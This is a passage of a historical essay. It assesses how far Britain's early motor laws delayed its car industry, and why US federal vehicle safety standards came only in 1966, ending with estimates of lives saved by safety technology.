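The early motor laws probably delayed British car making by a few years. Britain never led in petrol cars. Its early lead was in steam carriages, which had failed as a business before Parliament passed the 1865 Act. Popular accounts claim the laws did much more harm. Kyprianou calls the Act a "crushing blow" to the early car industry, and Keith Lindsey reports a long-standing belief that it cost Britain its lead over France, Germany and the United States.

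The claim is that British firms would have made and sold more cars before 1896 without the crew of three, the walker and the 4 mph limit, and that missing this experience left them weaker than foreign rivals long afterwards. The evidence is much stronger for a late start than for lasting harm.

### The years that count

The strict rules applied for 31 years, but Benz did not patent his car until 1886, and there was hardly an industry for Britain to join for some years after that. Foreman-Peck (2019) reports in *An American and European Technological Difference* that the French firm Panhard et Levassor worked out the basic design of the motor car in the 1890s. By 1893 its customers included six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents. Only 21 vehicles qualified for the first French trial, from Paris to Rouen, in 1894. Britain therefore had no working foreign industry to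 fall behind until about 1890, six years before Parliament lifted the rules.

Autocar describes Britain in 1895 as a decade behind France and Germany, with no car maker and perhaps six cars. The number of cars may be about right, but a decade is too long a gap, since not even Benz had sold a car by 1885. *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, is more accurate in saying that the Acts stopped the car from becoming established "for a few years", although it repeats the doubtful story that Parliament passed them to protect the railways.

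Before the mid-1880s, the only road vehicles the law could hold back were steam-powered. The heavy steam trade survived the law. According to Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, perhaps 8,000 traction engines were still threshing and travelling the roads in the 1890s. Their owners paid for a third crew member and put up with road closures, which made haulage more expensive, but farmers and contractors bore that cost, and it had little to do with cars.

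The law might have done more harm by discouraging light steam carriages. Foreman-Peck argues that these became practical only late in the century, with better metals, rubber tyres and liquid fuel. Earlier carriages burned coal and were heavy and hard to steer. The "flash" boiler, which Léon Serpollet patented in France in 1887, was also important. Its hot tubes turned water to steam almost at once, so the driver did not have to wait for a large boiler to heat up.

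British engineers might have solved these problems sooner if they could have sold the result, and nobody can count the experiments they did not make. But France and Germany had no flag law, and neither country had a thriving trade in light steam carriages before 1885, so Britain probably did not miss much in those years.

### Edward Butler's tricycle

Edward Butler's petrol tricycle is the clearest case of a British car that the law stopped. He showed plans for it at a London cycle show in 1884, before Benz patented his car, and applied for a British patent in 1887. A fire-engine company in Greenwich built it the following year. The driver sat between the two front wheels, and a small water-cooled engine drove the single rear wheel at up to 10 mph. It had a radiator and a float-fed carburettor, which keeps the fuel at a steady level. The German engineer Wilhelm Maybach developed the same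 kind of carburettor about five years later.

The law required three people to attend Butler's small machine and limited it to walking pace. In 1890 he wrote in the magazine *English Mechanic* that he had stopped developing it because "the authorities do not countenance its use on the roads". He turned to engines for boats and workshops.

Butler's explanation deserves some weight because he gave it five years before the campaign to change the law, when he had no bill to promote. But he was explaining a commercial disappointment, and the law was not his only problem. His company obtained an American patent in 1890, and *Scientific American* described the tricycle in 1891, yet no foreign manufacturer seems to have taken it up. He broke the machine up for scrap in 1896, when the rules were about to change, and sold the patent rights to Harry Lawson. By then, six years of foreign progress may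 have made the design outdated. The law very likely ended Butler's road tests, but nobody knows whether customers would have bought the tricycle.

### What ministers and historians concluded

Henry Chaplin was half right when he complained in June 1896 that England was "greatly behind other countries". According to Hansard, he told the Commons that people in America and on the Continent, "especially in France", already made great use of light motor vehicles. France did have a working industry, but America had very little. Only six vehicles had entered the Chicago trial the previous year, and two had finished. Chaplin was also trying to get a bill through a tired House late in the session, which gave him a reason to make the contrast sound stark.

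Economic historians disagree about the Act. Foreman-Peck argues in the earlier of his two papers that it markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain. When the law restricts a market, entrepreneurs have little reason to prepare for it until someone has shown that it exists, and by then foreign competitors are ahead. The argument is persuasive, and it fits the lack of complaints from British firms before 1895.

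In his 2019 paper, Foreman-Peck writes that safety legislation, and then patents, held back the British industry, leaving much of the market to French imports. But he was studying why Americans built steam cars, and he did not estimate the law's effect. He relied instead on a 1946 history of the industry published by the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a trade association that had an interest in whether regulation was seen to have hurt its members. Foreman-Peck also notes that the economic historian S. B. Saul, who studied the British motor industry before 1914, did not think the law had held it back.

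### Road rules in France and Germany

French motorists had rules too. From 1893 the Paris police required drivers to hold a certificate of competence, and in 1899 a national decree limited cars to 30 km/h (about 19 mph) in open country and 20 km/h (about 12 mph) in towns. In 1896 Charles Tanner told the Commons that Paris was trying to stop cars in its streets altogether, but he was mocking Chaplin's bill and gave no evidence. Some French officials were hostile to cars, however. In 1898 the Prefect of Paris tried to prevent a race to Amsterdam, and according to Foreman-Peck the organisers avoided the ban by starting earlier.

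The important difference is that French makers could test their cars on public roads. They did so in long races, which exposed weak designs and gave every manufacturer results to learn from. Foreman-Peck's figures show how quickly the cars improved:

| French race | Average speed of finishers | Speed limit for the lightest cars in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| June 1895 | 11.8 mph | 4 mph |
| September 1896 | 14.3 mph | 4 mph |
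| July 1898 | 21.8 mph | 12 mph |
| March 1900 | 30.8 mph | 12 mph |

The races ranged from 125 miles to more than 1,000, so the speeds are not strictly comparable. Still, a British firm that raced a competitive car on an ordinary road would have broken the law before 1896 and for years afterwards. The 1896 speed limit, and not only the old flag law, therefore hampered British development. Some of the French advantage was unrelated to motor law, however, because the French state had built excellent roads for defence and central control long before cars arrived.

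Germany is a useful comparison because it produced the first petrol cars but was slow to use them. Officials thought the railways adequate and restricted road vehicles. The city council in Mainz refused to let a large company run motor cabs, and the cost of required annual safety checks discouraged people from owning steam vehicles. In 1900 Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles.

Each German state had its own rules, and some were mild. Foreman-Peck cites Bavarian regulations of 1902 that required special permission only for cars weighing more than four metric tons fully loaded. None of the German rules he describes is as severe as Britain's requirement of a crew of three and a 4 mph limit.

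Benz employed 800 people in Mannheim and made about 600 cars in 1900, despite the weak German market. A car maker could evidently survive restrictive officials at home by selling abroad, and British firms could in principle have done the same before 1896. But they would have had to develop their cars on private land, or on public roads in the hope that the police would ignore them, as they ignored Evelyn Ellis. British law therefore did its greatest damage by making cars hard to test, since exports could make up for a shortage of customers at home.

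### How fast Britain caught up

Figures for British output around 1900 are poor. A common estimate for that year is 175 cars, which is best taken to mean "very few". Later figures are firmer:

| Year | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | about 175 | 4,800–5,800 | about 800 | 4,192 |
| 1904 | – | about 16,900 | – | 21,692 |
| 1907 | 12,000 | – | – | – |
| 1913 | 34,000 | 45,000 | 23,000 | about 400,000 |

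Foreman-Peck supplies the American figures for 1900 and 1904, the French figure for 1904 and the higher French figure for 1900. The later rows come from Grace's Guide's *1907 Automotive Facts and Figures* and *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*. The British totals for 1907 and 1913 include commercial vehicles, but the foreign totals may not.

Britain's lag behind France can be roughly estimated by assuming that French output grew at a steady rate between the years in the table. On that assumption, France was making 12,000 vehicles a year by about the end of 1902. Britain reached that level in 1907, a little over four years later. French output passed 34,000, Britain's level in 1913, in about 1910, so the gap had narrowed to less than three years.

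Ford accounted for much of that narrowing. In 1913 its British factory made 6,139 cars from kits shipped from the United States, more than twice as many as Wolseley, the largest British firm. Excluding Ford, Britain was still about four years behind France, but its output had risen from roughly half of France's in 1907 to about three-fifths. Britain had also overtaken Germany, where the car was invented.

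Trade figures show a similar recovery. In 1907 Britain imported 4,819 cars and exported 2,322. By 1913 it imported 6,600 and exported about 7,500. The recovery was less complete than these numbers suggest. Grace's Guide has another set of figures, probably including parts, that still puts imports at £7.3 million a year and exports at £3.8 million.

New firms appeared quickly once the law changed. Foreman-Peck counts 334 British car makers entering the business between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France, 94 in Germany and 630 in the United States. The count comes from a directory published in London, which may have listed small British makers more fully than French ones, and it gives a firm that built two cars the same weight as a major maker like Panhard. Even so, British engineers and investors were clearly not too discouraged to start car companies.

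Some British cars were soon competitive. Foreman-Peck analysed the prices of 42 cars that finished a 650-mile British trial in 1902. For each one, he estimated the lowest price at which the market would supply a car with the same power, number of cylinders and fuel consumption, then measured how far the actual price was above it. A Wolseley came second closest to its lowest price. Three Daimlers were among the fourteen cars furthest above theirs. This measured value for money rather than quality, since the most overpriced car, a Panhard, won the highest marks in the trial.

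Ville (1990), in *The Motor Vehicle Industry*, likewise argues that the steady progress of British motor engineering casts doubt on Britain's supposed technological backwardness. A firm that started late did not have to repeat all the early experiments. De Dion-Bouton sold its engines separately, including abroad, and half of the ninety exhibitors at an 1898 Paris show used them. Being behind in 1896 was therefore less of a handicap than if every maker had had to invent its own engine.

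### Other explanations for the slow start

The law was not the only reason Britain started late. Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023), a local history article, also cites successful railways and cheap coal. Good trains may well have meant that few people felt they needed a car before they had seen one. But the railways were still running after 1896, and British buyers soon gave French makers a strong export market. By 1907 Britain had more than 60,000 registered motor vehicles. That demand is easier to explain if customers had been waiting for a lawful car than if they had been satisfied with trains.

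Cheap coal is a poor explanation for the shortage of British cars. It made steam attractive for heavy work, and British steam lorries flourished long after steam cars had vanished. But about nine in ten cars on British roads in 1902 had petrol engines, and 294 of the 334 new British makers used them. Foreman-Peck puts the price of petrol in England, France and Germany at perhaps double the American price, so fuel costs cannot explain why France moved faster than Britain. At most, coal kept some established engineering firms interested in steam. The failure of the 1830s steam carriages may also have made investors wary, although half a century had passed.

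Harry Lawson's patents did more damage, but only after the old rules had gone. Lawson tried to control the new industry by buying the British rights to foreign inventions and charging other makers to use them. Herbert Austin, then working at Wolseley, abandoned an early car design because of a Lawson patent. In 1901 the threat of these charges ended, and the number of new British makers of petrol cars peaked at 92. French and German entries peaked in the same year, so the end of the patent threat probably did not cause the British peak.

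Lawson also absorbed a great deal of money. In May 1896 he launched the Great Horseless Carriage Company with a capital of £750,000. Veteran Car Run's *An Interesting Read* (2019) summarises a paper on Lawson that John Scott Montagu, the future Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, gave to the Automobile Club in February 1900. Montagu said that £500,000 of the capital went to Lawson's own patent business, the British Motor Syndicate, for patents that were by 1900 "of little or no value". He did not distinguish clearly between money invested and shares issued, so the real loss may have been smaller. He feared that Lawson's failures would frighten investors away from sounder firms.

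Montagu also blamed the manufacturers. He thought they should have hired experienced workers from the Continent and copied the best foreign cars "slavishly", instead of learning the business from the beginning. He had every reason to dislike motor laws, which makes it more credible that he put so much of the blame on finance and management. But both problems were partly connected to the law. Lawson bought the Daimler rights while British motorists could barely use a car, when few local firms would have wanted to bid against him. British makers lacked experience in 1900 partly because the law had made it hard to gain any before 1896.

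Britain had the skills to make cars. Thoms and Donelly, in *The Coventry Motor-Car Industry*, trace the city's motor trade to its bicycle makers and machine-tool firms, which had grown up since 1869. The bicycle boom peaked in 1896, the year Parliament relaxed the restrictions on cars. Firms that could sell every bicycle they made had little immediate reason to risk money on cars. The boom could explain a year or two of hesitation after the law changed, but not the absence of car makers before then.

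Some business historians consider the flag law unimportant and blame engineering habits instead. Large engineering companies mostly stayed out of the motor trade at first, and the firms that entered it cared more about individual design and workmanship than about cheap production. Thoms and Donelly find that skilled craftsmen still did most of the work in Coventry's car factories in 1914. Saul's figures for individual firms, reproduced in Grace's Guide, show that production remained small, with only eight companies making more than 1,000 cars in 1913, one of them Ford.

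These habits and the size of the market explain the American lead much better than the law does. In 1900 the United States made fewer cars than France, and most American cars ran on steam or electricity. By 1913 American output had grown almost a hundredfold. American makers had a huge home market behind a 45 per cent tariff, while Britain let foreign cars in freely. The gap opened after Parliament had repealed the flag-era rules for cars, and France, which had never had such rules, also fell far behind the Americans.

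### How much delay the law explains

The law almost certainly reduced the number of cars on British roads before 1896, since few people would buy a car that needed a crew of three and could not legally go faster than a pedestrian. It also very probably delayed the start of British manufacturing, because it discouraged testing as well as sales. The number of firms that entered the trade soon after the rules changed also suggests a delay.

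A reasonable estimate is that the rules delayed the British motor industry by two to five years. Five years is close to both the time between the start of regular car making in France and the 1896 Act, and Britain's four-year lag in 1907. It would be right only if British firms would have started almost as early as the French ones without the rules. Two years allows for Lawson's patents, the bicycle boom, poor management and roads worse than France's, which would have slowed British makers under any law.

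The late start may still have mattered in 1913, though this is much less certain. French makers had used the early 1890s to build experience, suppliers and reputations, and Britain's free trade let them sell to British customers from the first day. But British output was growing faster than France's, and Britain passed France in 1932 to become Europe's largest car producer.

The Act very probably did not keep Britain from leading the world in cars, despite the popular claim that it did. The decisive inventions came from Germany, the early industry developed in France, and American mass production would have overtaken British carmakers even if they had started five years sooner.

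## Why American vehicle safety rules came so late, and what the delay cost

American car makers overtook Europe under state laws that regulated speed and drivers but included few rules on how cars were built. Congress did not let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars until 1966, when road accidents killed about 50,900 Americans. The delay was partly due to industry influence and partly because few people before the 1940s studied how the inside of a car injures its occupants. A law passed ten years earlier would probably have saved 10,000 to 40,000 lives. That is a serious loss, but small compared with the 860,000 lives that vehicle safety technology has saved since 1968, according to official figures.

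### The first state laws

In 1894, Vermont passed a warning rule much like Britain's. Anyone in charge of a steam-powered vehicle on a public road had to send a person "of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile ahead, more than three times the British distance. At night this person carried a red light. According to VTDigger's *Then Again* (2022), the first car in the state, a steamer, did not arrive until 1898. The legislature had repealed the rule in 1896, so it never hindered a Vermont motorist.

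In May 1901 Connecticut limited motor vehicles to 12 mph in cities and 15 mph elsewhere. Drivers had to slow down when they met a horse and stop if it seemed frightened. *Setting Speed Limits*, a local history article, puts the maximum fine at $200, when an average car cost $920. It also calls Connecticut the first state to regulate automobiles, which is true only if Vermont's earlier rule for steam vehicles does not count. The police had no accurate way to measure speed, and Today in Connecticut History's *May 21* (2026) suggests that the size of the fine deterred drivers more than the chance of being caught.

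Legislators wrote most of these laws with horses in mind. The Maine Legislature (1903) made drivers stop when a rider raised a hand, as Britain had done in 1865, and required a bell that people could hear 300 feet away. Kentucky's 1904 law was largely about not startling horses, according to the Kentucky Historical Society's *Horseless Carriages and Horses*. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly required mufflers and lamps in 1905. These equipment rules protected other road users from noise and surprise but did nothing for people inside a crashing car.

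States also began registering cars and licensing drivers. New York started registering cars in 1901, and Vermont followed in 1904 and still had only 373 cars two years later. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903, but South Dakota waited until 1954. Registration spread faster than licensing, perhaps because it raised money as well as helping the police.

### The Pennsylvania dismantling bill

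Jalopnik's *This Governor Vetoed America's Worst Automotive Law* tells a popular story that the Pennsylvania legislature voted unanimously in 1896 to make drivers who met livestock take their cars apart and hide the pieces behind bushes, and that Governor Daniel Hastings then vetoed the bill. The article gives no bill number, legislative record or newspaper report.

The story is undocumented and probably false. Pennsylvania's legislature held its regular sessions in odd-numbered years, so it should not have been passing bills in 1896. The story more likely came from a set of rules attributed to a Pennsylvania farmers' anti-automobile society. Bolton Community News' *100th Anniversary of American Automobile Manufacturing* (1996) quotes some of these rules, which required drivers to send up a rocket every mile at night and to cover the car with a blanket when they met a team of horses. Common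 versions of the list add that if a horse still refused to pass, the driver should dismantle the car and hide the parts in the bushes.

These rules may have been a joke, and even their date is uncertain. The Bolton article places them early in the twentieth century, while Jalopnik's *Off-Roading In The '20s Called For Camouflage Blankets, Fireworks And A Gun* puts them in the 1920s. Pennsylvania's actual requirements were ordinary, as described in a 1903 newspaper report that Gardner Library's *The “Tractobile”* reprints. The report says drivers had to slow down for teams of horses, display a registration number and stop for the police.

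### The Cincinnati vote on speed governors

By the 1920s pedestrian deaths were a much bigger concern than frightened horses. Cars probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in that decade, and about three-quarters of the victims in cities were on foot. Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) shows that most city people still thought of the street as a public space where anyone could walk and children could play. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. The median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph in 1906, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its own limit only from 8 mph to 10.

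Such speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so some people wanted to build the limit into the car with a governor, a device that stops the engine from driving the vehicle above a set speed. In 1923, campaigners in Cincinnati, Ohio, collected 42,000 signatures, from more than a tenth of the city's population, for a local law requiring governors set at 25 mph.

Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that the proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Opponents had spent $7,365.50 and warned in full-page advertisements that the law would build a wall around the city and make it a national joke. Supporters had spent $1,392.66, all of it from one businessman, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915.

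Money alone is a weak explanation for the plan's defeat by more than six to one. The Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council, neither of which sold cars, also opposed it. The plan would have required visitors to have governors too, and drivers could get around the device by coasting downhill in neutral. Many who signed the petition may have wanted a vote but not the law. Still, the idea had support among police chiefs, who favoured compulsory governors by 318 to 161 in a 1926 magazine survey, although they suggested an average limit of about 35 mph.

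Norton argues that the vote frightened the motor industry more than any other event of the period. Dealers, clubs and manufacturers concluded that they could not keep fighting one proposal at a time and had to change what people thought streets were for.

### How crossing the street became "jaywalking"

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was originally someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Motorists turned the word against pedestrians who crossed wherever they liked. In safety campaigns before and after 1920, Boy Scouts handed warning cards to offenders, and in a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

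Motor clubs paid for much of this publicity. From 1923 the Chicago Motor Club bought newspaper space to argue that reckless pedestrians caused almost 90 per cent of collisions between cars and people. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, created an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and the chamber sent back statistics with its own conclusions about who was to blame. George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, had announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents.

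In November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, complained that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen" for the industry's own failings. Norton's search of five large newspapers found 124 articles using the word in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion, although the word was already spreading through safety campaigns that police forces and safety councils also supported.

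Los Angeles wrote the new attitude into law in January 1925, requiring pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. A coalition of transport interests, led by a regional sales manager for the car maker Studebaker, had hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to write the ordinance. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay fines and educate people first. Police blew whistles at offenders, who usually hurried back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd.

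The industry had less influence than this account may suggest. Cincinnati had already restricted pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks in 1917, in exchange for speed limits of 8 mph downtown and 15 mph in residential districts. Norton finds that even in Los Angeles, most people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. The lasting change was in whom people blamed when a car hit someone.

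### Hoover's conferences and the model codes

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called the first national conference on street safety in December 1924. More than 900 delegates attended, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). The report of the second National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) lists ten sponsoring associations. Three represented motorists, taxi owners or car makers, two represented railways, and others represented insurers, researchers and business in general. This is a more mixed group than the one described in Longreads' *The Year That Cars Took the Roads Away from Pedestrians* (2014), which states that all the biggest participants represented the car industry.

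Motoring interests did hold important positions. Graham, who ran the accident news service, chaired the public relations committee, which also directed preparations for the second conference. A lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California drafted the model state law, and an official of the American Automobile Association was secretary of the committee responsible for it.

That model, the Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926, covered registration, driver licensing and rules of the road. The conference wanted states to impose "adequate fines" on pedestrians who broke traffic rules, but it only "urged" manufacturers to keep improving brakes, controls, headlamps and the driver's view. The first conference had considered rules for equipment, but delegates were thinking about how to prevent crashes, not how people might survive them.

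Vehicle safety rules came late partly because the causes of accidents were poorly understood. Hoover told the delegates that they were trying to stop accidents without knowing their fundamental causes, and the conference asked for a national research programme that would include vehicle design. Hoover also said that the states, not the federal government, had to solve the problem. A study he cited suggested that state action worked. It found that accident risk was 25 to 30 per cent lower in states with modern motor laws, although those states may have differed in other ways.

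A model ordinance for cities followed in 1928. Los Angeles already had rules taking away pedestrians' access to the street, although Longreads calls the model ordinance the first to do so. *City Traffic*, a 1929 newspaper report on Papers Past, said the ordinance's main proposals closely followed the Los Angeles code. In *The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, C. W. Stark, the drafting committee's secretary, presented it as a compromise. Where there was no signal or police officer, pedestrians had an absolute right of way on crosswalks, marked or unmarked, and drivers had to stop for them if necessary. Elsewhere pedestrians had to give way to cars, and where signals or police controlled traffic they could cross only at crosswalks.

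In the abstract of *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton argues that Americans of the 1920s did respond to road deaths, but in ways that later generations no longer recognised as safety policy. According to UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises his scheme, officials from the 1920s to the 1960s used engineering, education and enforcement to improve roads and people's behaviour. They did not turn to crashworthiness, a vehicle's ability to protect people in a crash, until the 1960s.

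### What the courts could do

Courts might have pushed car makers towards safer designs without any new statute. But before 1916, an injured person in the United States could generally sue a negligent manufacturer only if they had bought the product directly from it. Most drivers bought from a dealer, so they had no claim against the maker.

A wheel made of defective wood crumbled on Donald MacPherson's Buick and threw him from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and not inspected it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*, the question was whether the maker owed a duty of care to anyone except the immediate purchaser. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that it did. He reasoned that a badly made car was plainly dangerous and that Buick knew the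 dealer would sell it to someone else. Courts in other states gradually adopted the same rule.

The decision gave makers a good reason to test their wheels, but much less reason to change a dangerous design, such as a rigid steering column that could crush the driver's chest. In *Evans v General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer had no duty to make a car safe in a crash, because crashing was not the car's intended purpose. Another appeals court took the opposite view two years later in *Larsen v General Motors*, a case about a steering column.

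This history weakens Dickinson's argument that general law can adapt to new machines case by case. Negligence law did adapt, but courts took about half a century to extend liability from a faulty wheel to a dangerous design, and by then Congress had acted. Judges can also decide only the cases people bring, and injured people had little basis for a lawsuit until researchers could show that a different steering column would have saved a driver.

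### Crash research before 1966

In the 1930s Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit, treated many passengers whose faces had struck dashboards, and urged manufacturers to pad them and remove projecting knobs. His patients' injuries were good evidence of a hazard, but one doctor's cases could not show how many deaths padding would prevent.

Hugh DeHaven supplied a more general theory. He had survived an aeroplane crash while training as a pilot in 1917 and wondered why others had not. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if the forces are spread over a wide area and the body slows gradually. In a car, that meant keeping people in their seats and giving them something soft or yielding to hit.

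DeHaven's research group at Cornell University began collecting police and medical reports on car crashes in the early 1950s. It found that people thrown out of a car were much more likely to die, which suggested the need for seat belts and stronger door latches. Colonel John Stapp of the US Air Force rode rocket sleds to learn what a person in a harness could survive. In 1954 he decelerated from more than 600 mph in under two seconds and recovered.

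Manufacturers used some of this work. Ford's 1956 cars had stronger latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver, with lap belts and a padded dashboard as options. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". But the 1956 sales were a poor test, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. In 1959, Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, which holds the chest as well as the hips.

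By the late 1950s, researchers knew enough to justify some vehicle standards. State legislatures acted first. Wisconsin required front seat belts in new cars starting with the 1962 models, other states copied it, and manufacturers made front lap belts standard on most cars by 1964. That year Congress also authorised safety standards for cars bought by the federal government, a large customer, but not for cars sold to private buyers.

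### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 Act

Road deaths rose by about 40 per cent between 1960 and 1966, which made the old approach harder to defend. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. Its first chapter attacked the rear suspension of the early Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car. Its more important argument, taken from crash research, was that manufacturers could soften the "second collision", when an occupant's body hits the inside of the car, even if nobody could stop drivers from making mistakes.

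GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, who was advising a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff. They questioned his friends and acquaintances about his politics and private life. When the press reported this, Ribicoff called GM's president, James Roche, to a televised hearing on 22 March 1966, where Roche apologised. Nader later sued GM for invasion of privacy and settled for $425,000.

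The scandal changed the bill already before Congress. President Lyndon Johnson's original proposal would have allowed, but not required, the government to set standards, and manufacturers were asking for time to act voluntarily. The final National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to set them. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its own 371 to 0 in August. Johnson signed the Act in September, and a new federal agency, today's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to issue the first standards within months.

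A unanimous vote after decades of inaction suggests that a lack of public attention had held regulation back. But the scandal would have achieved less without twenty years of crash research, the state seat belt laws and the standards already prepared for government cars, which gave officials something to copy. The early Corvair, Nader's most famous example, was one of his weaker ones, since federal tests published in 1972 found that it handled no worse than comparable cars of its time.

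### Deaths and deaths per mile

The federal government's historical series shows why people could disagree about whether the roads were becoming more dangerous:

| Year | Road deaths (rounded) | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 31,200 | 15.1 |
| 1937 | 37,800 | 14.0 |
| 1950 | 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,400 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 |
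| 1990 | 44,600 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 36,400 | 1.1 |

Traffic deaths nearly tripled between 1921 and 1960, but deaths per mile driven fell by almost four-fifths. Officials and manufacturers could honestly believe that better roads, better drivers and gradual improvements to cars were working. But the rate per mile rose between 1960 and 1966.

The table makes it hard to credit the 1966 Act with all of the later improvement. Deaths per mile fell by about 4 per cent a year from 1921 to 1960, without federal vehicle standards, and by about 3 per cent a year from 1966 to 2019. But early progress may have been easier, since drivers were learning, towns were installing traffic lights and fewer people were walking among the cars. The trend cannot show what would have happened after 1966 without standards. To estimate that, researchers have to look at particular safety devices.

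### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* explains the agency's method. Researchers first compare crashes of the same models built just before and just after makers added a device, to find the percentage by which the device reduces deaths. They then start with real fatal crashes and calculate how many more people would have died without the devices, removing one device at a time.

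Kahane's example starts with 381 drivers who died in head-on crashes while wearing three-point belts, in cars with air bags and steering columns designed to absorb energy:

1. Air bags reduce deaths among such drivers by 25.3 per cent, so without them about 510 would have died.
2. Belts reduce deaths by 42 per cent, so without belts as well the figure would have been 879.
3. Energy-absorbing columns reduce deaths by 12.1 per cent, so with none of the three devices 1,000 would have died.

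The three devices together therefore saved 619 people. Removing them in a different order would change the number of lives attributed to each, but not the total.

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The yearly number rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. An update by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, covers 1968 to 2019 and puts the total above 860,000. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.) They estimate that the equipment cost about $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including extra fuel, and avoided $3.7 trillion in economic losses. The estimated benefits rise to $17.3 trillion if the value people place on life and health is included.

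NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths. In the study itself, Simons and colleagues attribute only 552,174 of them, or 64 per cent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. For the first years, 1968 to 1975, they attribute a much smaller share to the standards, about 4,400 of the roughly 15,600 lives saved.

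Even this division is uncertain, because manufacturers made some "voluntary" improvements under legal pressure. They made lap belts standard after states had begun to require them, and introduced some improvements as they prepared for federal rules. Law as a whole, including state law, therefore probably had a larger effect than the share attributed to the federal standards, at least in the early years.

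### Peltzman's challenge and the replies

NHTSA mostly takes crashes as given and estimates who would have survived them. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that because a safer car makes a crash less harmful to the driver, the driver has less reason to be careful and may drive faster or take more chances. Economists now call this the Peltzman effect, or risk compensation.

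Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model how the death rate depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then predicted death rates after 1965 without the new standards and compared them with the actual rates. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. His national figures suggested that the standards had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, although his comparison between states did not show the same shift.

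Critics attacked both Peltzman's data and his model. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with pedestrians during a boom in motorcycling, so a rise in that group's deaths did not necessarily mean that car drivers had become more reckless. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that the result depended heavily on the mathematical form of the model, and that other reasonable forms implied that the standards had saved thousands of lives. In 1981 Robertson compared vehicles built before and after the standards and estimated that regulation had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. That was probably too high, since Kahane's later model gives about 14,000 for all safety technology in those years.

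Kahane's figures also help to explain Peltzman's result. Kahane estimated the reduction in occupant deaths at about 5 per cent in 1972, the last year Peltzman studied, when most cars on the road were still old and many people left their belts unfastened. A model of national trends could easily miss an effect that small. Peltzman was therefore right that the 20 per cent claim was too high for the early 1970s, but his data could not show that the standards saved nobody.

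Later evidence is harder to reconcile with a complete offset. In a 2003 study of state seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants, with no significant increase in deaths among other road users. Their estimate of the benefit was smaller than the government's. Pedestrian deaths also fell from about 8,000 in 1980 to about 4,100 in 2009, while cars became much safer for their occupants, although Americans may also have walked less. Some drivers surely take more risks in safer cars, so NHTSA's totals may be somewhat too high, but the evidence favours a large net saving of lives.

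### What an earlier law could have saved

Much of the equipment that protects people today was available, or nearly so, when Congress acted. The table uses Kahane's estimates for a single recent year:

| Safety measure | When it became available | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Lap belts around 1950, three-point belts in 1959 | 15,485 |
| Frontal air bags | 1970s | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 1967 models | 2,407 |
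| Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to prevent skids | 1990s | 1,362 |
| Safer instrument panels and head protection | Padding from the 1950s, later improvements in the 1990s | 1,350 |
| Stronger door locks | 1956 models | 1,127 |

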